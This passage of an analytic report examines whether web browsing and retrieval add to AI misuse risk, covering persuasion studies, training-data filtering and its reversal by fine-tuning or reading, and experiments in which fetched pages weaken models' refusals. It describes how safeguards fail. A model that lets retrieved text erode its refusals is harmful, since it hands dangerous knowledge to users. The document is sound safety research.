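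The researchers then limited the models to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The limit also reduced words and speed, so the test does not show that making fewer claims caused the models to lose their advantage. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, for both people and models.

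Extra claims also seem to have diminishing returns. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, 25 more claims should have added 7.5 points, but the unrestricted models gained only 4.2 points over the restricted ones.

Whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Persuasion was about as strongly linked to false claims as to true ones.

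In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral conversation did, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years. This shows that the models can affect what people do with real money, although the amount was small.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models' effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change many people's politics for long, but a chatbot that someone uses every day has many more opportunities to persuade them.

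### Would web search help a propagandist?

If facts persuade more than named techniques, ordinary web search may be more useful to a propagandist than the literature on persuasion. A model arguing about hospital waiting times needs figures from official statistics and newspapers, which no filter for dangerous content would block. The literature's most useful lesson is simply to use plenty of facts, and anyone who has read a news report about Hackenburg and colleagues' work already knows it. Blocking persuasion research would inconvenience people who design health campaigns and fraud warnings but would barely hinder propagandists.

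Web search would not necessarily make a model much more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted models replied in under a second, which left almost no time to search the web and read pages. They seem to have produced their 37 claims per conversation from what they had learned in training. A model that can already make plenty of claims may gain little from finding more, especially if each additional claim adds less to the persuasive effect.

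Search would probably make the claims more accurate, but the experiments suggest that accuracy does little to persuade listeners who cannot tell true claims from false ones. Accuracy could matter more when an opponent or journalist is checking. Search would also provide information about events after a model's training cut-off, such as last week's budget, or local facts that the model never learned.

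No published study appears to have tested any of this directly. A direct test would compare three versions of the same model: one without web access, one with ordinary search, and one without search but with selected persuasion research in its context. Hackenburg and colleagues' two sets of experiments randomly assigned instructions or persuaders, but neither varied web access. The claim that ordinary search matters more than access to persuasion research is therefore still an inference from the effects of facts and techniques.

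Online propaganda also has to reach people before it can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to have long conversations, which few strangers on social media would agree to. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, so results from conversations overstate how persuasive a post or an article would be.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example of how much reach matters. A ChatGPT user linked to a Russian propaganda network generated seven posts with a single request, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The texts came from the same batch, so audience size probably explains most of the difference.

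### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

According to the same report, ChatGPT refused in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. The request came from a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's draft plan had six parts, including negative comments on social media, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies.

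At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report closely followed the earlier draft and mentioned hashtags the operation had launched. OpenAI found one of the hashtags on several platforms from late October, along with matching images and newly created accounts, and concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own machines.

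Much of this account depends on the user's own progress reports, and officials have reasons to exaggerate their work to superiors. OpenAI acknowledges in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that it cannot verify every claim in these reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) includes a denial from China's foreign ministry. The hashtag and the timing of the new accounts are better evidence, because OpenAI could check them independently.

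The refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The user had worked out the main lines of attack before asking, so ChatGPT could have improved the plan but would not have supplied the idea. Other models were available to write posts and draw images. The account doesn't mention web search, and the plan doesn't seem to have required access to research on persuasion.

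The campaign attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, the posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. OpenAI may have missed other material. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. These removals probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal.

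## Models that lack dangerous knowledge but can read it

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, so some developers filter sensitive text out of the training data. A model trained on the filtered data can still look up the missing information if it has web access.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection comes from filtering a model's training data, and how much of that protection disappears once the model can read about the filtered topic. The researchers, from EleutherAI (which releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models from scratch without most text on sensitive biology. They tested what the models knew, then gave them such text to read.

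### Filtering 410 million documents

The filter works in two stages. Software first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, which scores the text itself. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain blocklisted terms, such as a public-health leaflet about coughing that mentions pathogens. Running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

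O'Brien and colleagues' strictest version, the strong filter, skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught. It removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million documents (8.42%) used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Most were probably harmless. With the classifier switched on at an ordinary threshold, the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents. The classifier will have missed some sensitive documents, but the wide gap suggests the blocklist also caught many ordinary documents about medicine and biology.

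The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and differed only in their training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can beat random guessing on the original set without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

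On the 868 questions that remained, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered model 35%. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36% and 24%. The filtered model did no better than guessing in the harder format, but it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing in the easier one. Some of that lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Filtering lowered the average score on four general tests only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

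### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter was meant to remove. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model.

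That is a large advance on earlier safeguards, though the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That sum includes writing the questions, so it probably overstates the cost of the papers alone. But dangerous material might be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

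In addition to the filtering, the researchers tried teaching the models false biology. This added step gave no clear benefit and often raised the test scores, perhaps because even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing.

Somebody who already has the right papers does not need to retrain the model at all. They can simply let it read them.

### Closed book and open book

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of sensitive biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book test gave models only the question, while the open-book test also gave them the abstract containing the answer.

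The filtered models did poorly on the closed-book test and well on the open-book one. The paper shows the scores in a bar chart without exact values. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the work, the filtered model scored close to random guessing without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. A small gap remained, possibly because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

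The result partly reflects how the researchers designed the questions. If a non-expert finds a question trivial with the abstract in hand, a model that can read should find it easy too. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to a search tool that always returns the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. Real searches return mixed results, and a model that knows little biology may be worse at spotting a bad page or combining several good ones. The test shows that filtering cannot stop a model from extracting a fact from a page, but multiple-choice answers cannot establish whether a filtered model could plan a long experiment or diagnose a failed one from what it reads.

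Further training with circuit breaking helped more. This method trains the model on examples of the unwanted subject so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when the subject comes up. Filtered models with this training tended to fail the questions even when given the answer. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in models trained on unfiltered data, and no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the relevant text.

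Circuit breaking is more promising for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where users cannot retrain it freely. Even there it could cause problems, because a model that cannot process a virology abstract would not help a vaccine researcher. The main checks for side effects would not have revealed this problem, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left virology out of them.

The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP questions, only a few points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. They did not train the models to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A stronger model might infer some missing facts from related ones it had learned, which would make filtering less effective. It might also make better use of whatever it read.

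### Two footnotes about search

O'Brien and colleagues also say in a footnote that a model with a search tool probably gives limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is true almost by design for the open-book questions, since a non-expert with the abstract could answer them. The desk-based biology trials make the argument less convincing for longer tasks.

These models' ability to use dangerous information they read could also be an advantage. A company could train a model without sensitive knowledge, keep the relevant papers in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous customer could then use the same model, and the company could withdraw access to the papers without retraining it.

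This would work best for material that is not on the open web. If a paper is public, an unvetted customer can paste its text into the conversation or ask a browsing model to open it, so the company would have to control both. It would also have to decide whom to trust, a problem that is part of why the plan to restrict the H5N1 papers failed.

### Removing words instead of documents

When a harmless article contains one sensitive paragraph, a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire article. Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

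Rathi and Radford propose filtering individual tokens in the training data rather than whole documents. In one version, software replaces the unwanted tokens with a placeholder. In another, the model still sees the tokens but is not trained to predict them. Rathi and Radford used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of the rest of biology. For the same loss of biology knowledge, filtering tokens suppressed more medical knowledge than filtering documents did.

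The effect grew with model size. In the largest models trained, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, and the document-filtered one with about one-thirtieth. These ratios exaggerate the loss of ability, because errors fall so slowly as computing increases that even a moderate rise in errors corresponds to a huge difference in computing. Still, the token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often.

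Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model away from medical text at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, the model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach an unfiltered model's level on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such findings extend from language models to models of biological sequences.

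Better filtering might also make a model worse at reading about the filtered subject. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary could struggle with a medical page. That would hinder misuse but also make the model less useful to doctors. The computing ratios cannot show whether this happens, because they measure what a model learned in training, not what it can do with a page in its context.

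### What searching adds in general

Models have become very good at finding information on the web. BrowseComp, an OpenAI test, asks for facts that are hard to find there. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of scores from November 2025, includes early results of 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research and 68.9% for its later ChatGPT agent. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the model of that name, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 88.0% working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents.

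The search software and the number of searches allowed also affect the score. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives developers access to many models, compared four models with different search providers and limits. Its best result, 89.0%, came from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching.

A model with a high BrowseComp score can find obscure facts, but the score doesn't measure how much browsing improves the model's work on other tasks. Nawal and colleagues' searches suggest that much harmful material is easy to find, so exceptional search skill would matter mainly to someone who needed a detail buried in a single paper.

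Scores for the same model with and without tools are more informative. A table in R&D World shows that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5.5 rose from 41.4% to 52.2% with tools and Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%. Mythos 5 gained less partly because it had fewer questions left to get right. As a share of the questions each model missed without tools, the gain was about 18% for GPT-5.5 and 13% for Mythos 5. The table does not separate web search from other tools, so search may account for only part of either gain.

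### The same model with browsing switched off

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. In safety tests, OpenAI ran the model with and without browsing on several sets of misuse-related tasks. These included hacking challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. The scores below count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

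| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
| WMDP biology questions | 87% | 90% |

The large gains in hacking came mostly from answers already online. The challenges were public, and in many attempts the model found crucial steps, or the hidden text itself, in someone's account of solving the same challenge. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate per attempt with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% at college level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing.

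OpenAI calls it contamination when a model copies a solution it found online. That is correct for OpenAI's purposes, because copying a solution doesn't show that the model can hack. But a copied solution is just as useful to an attacker as one the model worked out itself. For a known flaw with published exploit code, the uncorrected scores, which include copied solutions, may therefore be the better guide to how much a model with browsing helps an attacker. The corrected scores are more relevant to flaws that nobody has written about. Many real cases fall in between, with a public description of the flaw but no working exploit.

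The gains in biology were small. Besides the results in the table, OpenAI reports a four-point gain on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. These questions were unpublished, so the model could not have found the answers posted online. Differences of one to four points on tests like these are hard to distinguish from chance.

Reading helped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models a lot and deep research very little. One reason is that the filtered models were given the right passage, while deep research had to find it. Another is that deep research already scored 87% on WMDP biology without browsing, so it had less to gain. OpenAI says its safeguards include removing sensitive weapons-related content from training data, but deep research still had most of the harmless knowledge that WMDP tests as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

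If the second reason matters most, web access partly undoes the effect of filtering. The more thoroughly a developer removes a subject from the training data, the more a web page about it can add to the model's abilities. A developer that relies on filtering would then need stricter controls on what the model can fetch than one whose model was trained on the subject.

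## Weaker refusals after a model has fetched a page

A web page can add to what a model knows, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and it can also make a model less likely to refuse. Developers have mostly trained refusals on contexts that contain little besides the user's question. When a model browses, its context also contains thousands of words written by other people, and refusal training seems to carry over imperfectly to that situation.

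A refusal is often the main barrier between a user and what the model learned in training. If a fetched page weakens that barrier, the model could reveal dangerous knowledge that the page itself does not contain, and a blocklist of dangerous pages would not prevent this.

### Five models with and without retrieval

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models three levels of access: none, Wikipedia, and the open web through the search engine DuckDuckGo. Four were open-weight models with three to seven billion parameters. The fifth was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. (The first preprint had the title *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*.)

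Two of their tests concern harmful requests. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, and SafeArena contains 250 harmful tasks for agents that use websites. A separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the share of requests each model refused. Yu and colleagues built two web agents with different software, so most of the web columns give a range.

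| Model | XSTest, no retrieval | XSTest, Wikipedia | XSTest, web | SafeArena, no retrieval | SafeArena, Wikipedia | SafeArena, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 85–89% | 75% | 68% | 57–63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55–82% | 90% | 62% | 67–72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 61–62% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78–83% | 88% | 63% | 57–61% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 78–79% | 86% | 57% | 47–57% |

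In the first preprint, Qwen's SafeArena figures matched its XSTest figures in every column, which looks like a copying error. The table uses the later version, where the SafeArena row is different but still shows a large drop.

All 30 refusal rates with retrieval are lower than the same model's rate without it, though some of the drops are within the margin of error. Yu and colleagues also write that refusals fall consistently as access widens, but this claim has weaker support because the open web added little to the effect of Wikipedia. Averaged over the five models, the SafeArena refusal rate was 84% without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and 60% or 61% with the web. On XSTest, one of the web agents refused slightly more often than the Wikipedia agent.

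They also write that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have been modified to remove their refusals. On these two tests, however, every agent in the main experiment refused more often than the uncensored version of the same model, and the paper's clearest examples come from tests of social bias. One supplementary experiment supports the claim for harmful requests. When Llama used a search method that matches documents by meaning, it refused 36% of SafeArena requests, compared with 54% for its uncensored version.

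Yu and colleagues then varied the search, using Llama. Retrieving a single document accounted for most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving ten documents through repeated searches lowered refusals only a little further. Better searches, which found the right document about three times as often, did not make the model less safe. On 250 harmless prompts, web access did not significantly change the safety scores.

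Adding a reminder to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering recovered about half of the average loss on SafeArena. But the reminder was unreliable. On XSTest, GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused 76% of requests with the reminder and 85% without it.

Model size also matters more than the paper suggests. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma. On XSTest, Wikipedia access cut refusals by 31 percentage points in the one-billion-parameter model and by six in the 27-billion-parameter one. On SafeArena, the drop was 58 points in the smaller of these models and 21 in the larger, which is still large. Yu and colleagues stress that the gap persists at every size.

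Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses. A retrieved document may change the model's task from judging a request to summarising sources, or the instructions to search and answer may weaken the effect of the safety instructions. The second hypothesis also points to a confound in the experiment. The agents received instructions that the bare models did not, so part of the drop may come from those instructions rather than the documents.

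### Harmless documents, harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used Wikipedia, which is tamer than the web at large, to test whether bad pages cause the drop in refusals. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a model answer from retrieved documents. The study put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs, and used a classifier to label the answers.

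The documents markedly changed the rate of unsafe answers in eight of the eleven models, mostly by raising it. Llama-3-8B had almost always refused without them, but its rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Yet 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question. With only those harmless sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

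An and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found two ways in which harmless text had led to harmful answers. Sometimes the model used the information for the opposite of its intended purpose. In one case, it used an explanation of why people deny climate change, and how to respond, to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added its own knowledge, although the researchers had told it to use only the documents.

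Gemma-7B gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with harmless documents than with none. But it also declined to answer 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it was probably just poor at reading them. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore result from a model's lack of ability as well as from good safeguards.

The answers counted as "unsafe" in the 9.2% figure were not all dangerous, because the risk categories include personal financial advice and unlicensed legal advice. The condition with documents also included an instruction to answer from them, which raises the same doubt as Yu and colleagues' agent instructions.

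*SafeSearch* (2025), a paper mainly about training safer search agents, reports a rise of similar size. The safest model it tested gave harmful answers to 1.9% of requests on one standard test by itself, and 11.2% as a search agent. Adding search results to every request was usually less safe than letting the model decide whether to search, since a model that chooses not to search never sees the results.

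### One request, five kinds of page

In these experiments, different requests brought back different documents, so it is hard to tell which property of a document weakened the refusal. Nawal and colleagues chose the pages themselves. For each of their 320 harmful requests, they looked for real web pages, one at each level of a five-level scale. The scale ran from pages that opposed the harmful act, for example by warning against it or debunking a false claim, to pages that supplied everything the request asked for. They found 1,405 of a possible 1,600 pages and saved copies so that every model read the same text.

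The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the main condition, the model received a harmful request and a page's address, fetched the page and answered. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

Mean harmfulness rose from 1.80 without retrieval to 2.66 with it, and the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. The starting score is high for models that are supposed to refuse, largely because of the 80 requests for copyrighted text, which already averaged 3.14 without a page and rose only to 3.30 with one. For the other 240 requests, the published averages imply a rise from about 1.35 to about 2.45. Including the copyright requests therefore makes the models look less safe without retrieval and makes the effect of retrieval look smaller. Scores for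 cybercrime requests rose most, by 1.50 points.

| Page in context | Mean harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Discusses the subject without supplying what the request asks for | 2.73 |
| Supplies part of it | 2.71 |
| Supplies most of it | 2.71 |
| Supplies all of it | 2.91 |

A relevant page that only discussed the subject raised harmfulness by 0.93 points, more than four-fifths of the rise from a page that supplied everything. Even the opposing pages raised it by 0.45 points, a result that Nawal and colleagues call the "Safe Source Paradox".

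Several of the unrelated pages came from searches for other harmful requests and contained dangerous material, but they did not raise the score. In a further run, the score averaged 1.80 across three unrelated subjects, the same as with no page. A page apparently weakens a refusal only if it concerns the subject of the request.

The effect of opposing pages is the least certain of these results. It was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma's score fell slightly. The average increase also depends heavily on the four models that are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Their scores rose by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

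The effects are smaller when estimated from the researchers' confidence intervals than in the table. The midpoints of the eight intervals for retrieval as a whole average about 0.64 points, compared with 0.86 in the table, and those for opposing pages average about 0.26, compared with 0.45. It is unclear why the two sets of figures differ. The size of the main effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly certain because all eight intervals for retrieval as a whole exclude zero.

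### Having begun the task

Nawal and colleagues propose two causes. The first, which they call commitment bias, is that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has begun the task by fetching a page.

One test changed the order of events, so that the model first fetched the page in response to a harmless request and received the harmful request only afterwards. With the same page and tool, mean harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44, and the score fell in seven of the eight models. When the page's text was pasted into the user's message, so that the model fetched nothing, the mean was similar, at 2.47.

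The reordering also gives the model a second turn, which may give it another chance to refuse. The researchers tested this on six models by adding a harmless exchange before the usual combined request. That lowered harmfulness by 0.10 points, about a third of the reduction from reordering in the same models, so the extra turn explains only part of the improvement.

Commitment bias accounts for about a quarter of the effect, or 0.22 points of the total rise of 0.86. The other three-quarters remained when the model had fetched the page before it saw the harmful request. Among the Qwen models, the part due to commitment bias shrank with size, from 0.41 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion.

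Separating the two steps had no obvious drawback on harmless questions. Accuracy on 94 trivia questions per model averaged 85% when the model read the page first and 69% when it fetched and answered in one go. But the order is hard to change in ordinary browsing, because a model usually has no reason to open a page until it has read the request. Fetching first suits products whose documents the company or user has picked in advance. It can also lead to more harmful answers. With opposing pages, DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 33% of requests when it fetched first and to 23% when it did both together.

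### Knowledge that was already there

The second proposed cause is that a relevant page activates knowledge already in the model. A warning about a crime names the crime and its methods and uses its vocabulary, which may be enough to prompt the model to write about them. Earlier, An and colleagues suspected a similar effect when models added their own knowledge to information from Wikipedia.

Nawal and colleagues looked for the source of the harmful detail in answers from two of the Qwen models, using 100 requests for each. An opposing page made the answer more harmful in 26 cases for one model and 28 for the other. In those cases the pages scored 2.35 and 1.93 on the harmfulness scale, while the answers scored 4.15 and 4.29. The answers were bound to score high because the researchers selected cases where harm had risen. The low scores for the pages are more informative, since a model cannot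 copy instructions from a page that does not contain them.

The wording of the answers is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Between 88% and 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page, but ordinary paraphrasing also produces new sequences. The researchers then compared the answers with what each model wrote about the same request when it had no page and its refusals were disabled. The answers shared more vocabulary with that text than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for one model and 10 of 11 for the other, but two answers to the same request would tend to share vocabulary anyway.

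In a better test, the researchers changed only the page and estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a typical refusal word.

| Page in context | Smaller Qwen model | Larger Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Opposing page with the words about the harmful subject replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

Replacing the words about the harmful subject restored most of the tendency to refuse, although the page still opposed the act. The refusals therefore seem to have weakened because of the subject matter, not because of the warning tone or the act of fetching. The measure is crude, because an answer can open with a typical refusal word and then comply. The choice of cases is also puzzling, because the paper describes 50 requests per model, drawn from the same 100, as ones where the page had raised harmfulness,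 but elsewhere counts only 26 and 28 such requests.

### An independent test of activation

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested the activation idea on five open-weight models from different families. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 987 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia, and used a balanced selection of 346. For each question, they gave the model either no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, or random harmless documents. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it so.

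Documents containing the answer raised the rate of harmful answers in all five models. Documents on the same subject that didn't contain the answer raised it clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly in Microsoft's Phi-4. In the other three models, the rate was about the same as without documents, or lower.

Nawal and colleagues' evidence about the source of the harmful detail comes entirely from Qwen models, so activation may be strong in Qwen but weak or absent in many other model families. The safety classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed only moderately with one another, but the general pattern held across them.

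The type of request may also explain some of the disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked questions with specific answers and left out requests to write harmful material. The questions from An and colleagues and from Nawal and colleagues included writing requests. A model that doesn't know a specific fact can leave the question unanswered, but it can always write some propaganda once it stops refusing.

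Models gave the fewest harmful answers when they were given random documents, partly because they replied that the documents did not contain the information. These replies count as safe in the totals, even though the models had failed to find an answer rather than refused on safety grounds. The low score for unrelated pages in Nawal and colleagues' experiment may have the same explanation, which would make it weaker evidence about activation than it appears.

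When a fetched page supplies the harmful detail, the uplift may be small, and a page filter could in principle stop it. If the page instead activates the model's own knowledge, the user gets information the page doesn't contain, and a filter would have to block warnings, news reports and fact-checks to prevent this. Removing dangerous material from the training data should work better against activation, because the model would not have learned the material. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a page that supplied the answer, so a developer would need to address both routes.

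### From the experiment to ordinary use

Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the answers. In their checks, it agreed reasonably well with a human reviewer on 400 answers, and a Google model agreed with it on whether an answer was harmful in 92% of about 800 cases. GPT-4o is probably a good enough judge for comparing conditions. But its scores, like those for the pages, measured how fully an answer met the request, not whether the content would work.

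The result for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret because the judge scored tool calls alongside written answers. After receiving the page, the model responded with a tool call instead of ordinary text in 47% of cases.

The experimenters also supplied the pages, all in English, so the experiment did not cover the model's decision to search. In a separate test, the researchers gave 11 models the harmful requests without a web address, asked them to consult the web, and recorded only whether they tried to fetch something. The smallest Qwen model did so for 85% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and OpenAI's o4-mini for 1.4%. A model that seldom starts a harmful search has few chances to be influenced by the results. Several filters that the researchers tested on the retrieval process reduced the effect of fetched pages on refusals but did not remove it.

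The effect of opposing pages was much smaller in some commercial models. With copyright requests excluded, mean harmfulness rose by 0.09 points for GPT-4 and by 0.07 for both o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rise of 0.07 is equivalent to about two requests in a hundred changing from outright refusal to full compliance. The rise was larger in other commercial models, at 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

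These small shifts in the commercial models came from the pages least likely to help a wrongdoer, so they do not show how those models respond to a page that supplies what the request asks for. In the open-weight models, such pages raised harmfulness more than twice as much as opposing pages did.

### Newer models

Researchers have tested some newer models, but without the comparison needed to show whether retrieval weakens their refusals. In October 2026, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, reused 296 of the pages that supplied everything a request asked for. They recorded whether each model fetched the page and whether it then gave a harmful answer. The table shows results for six of the ten models on requests in English. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate the share of all requests that ended in a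 harmful answer after a fetch.

| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 21.4% | about 11% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.1% | 34.7% | about 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.7% | about 22% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 34.1% | 77.2% | about 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 73.5% | about 29% |

The four commercial models fetched about 95% of the pages when asked for a harmless summary, but only 39% when the request was harmful. The two Claude models refused at similar overall rates, but Haiku mostly declined to fetch, while Sonnet more often refused after reading the page. An evaluation that counted only answers given after a fetch would make Haiku seem about twice as dangerous as Sonnet.

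Eighty of the 296 requests concern copyrighted text, so the totals overstate the risk of physical harm or crime. Without results for the same models with no page, it is impossible to tell whether the page weakened their refusals or they would have complied anyway. Gemma-4-31B's 77%, for example, could reflect a strong effect of retrieval or weak safeguards.

None of these papers tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or anything newer. Results for different sizes of Gemma and Qwen suggest that more capable models may lose less of their tendency to refuse, but those models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because sending them harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They invite researchers with internal access to run the test. A developer could do so easily by giving its current model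 the same harmful requests with no page, with a relevant page and with an unrelated one.

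## Material in other languages

Nawal and colleagues used only English-language pages in their main experiment, so the experiment leaves out at least half of the web. A technical report in Russian or Chinese was once useful mainly to people who could read the language, which limited its audience even though nobody designed this as a safeguard. A browsing model can find such a report, translate it and summarise it in answer to a single question, and the user may never notice what language it was in.

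Free translation tools had already weakened the language barrier, because anyone can get a rough translation of a page they have open. Finding the page is harder, because the searcher needs the right technical terms in a language they don't know and then has to choose among results they can't read. Any uplift from a multilingual model therefore probably comes more from searching than from translating. Relying on the model also adds a new risk, since a user who can't read the original can't spot a mistranslated quantity or a missing "not".

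### English and the rest of the web

Estimates of how much of the web is in English range from a fifth to a half. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, a research group that tracks languages online, counts pages instead and puts English at about 20%. The table gives the W3Techs shares first, then OBDILCI's shares for the whole web and for the million most-visited sites.

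| Language | Websites | Web pages | Pages on the most-visited sites |
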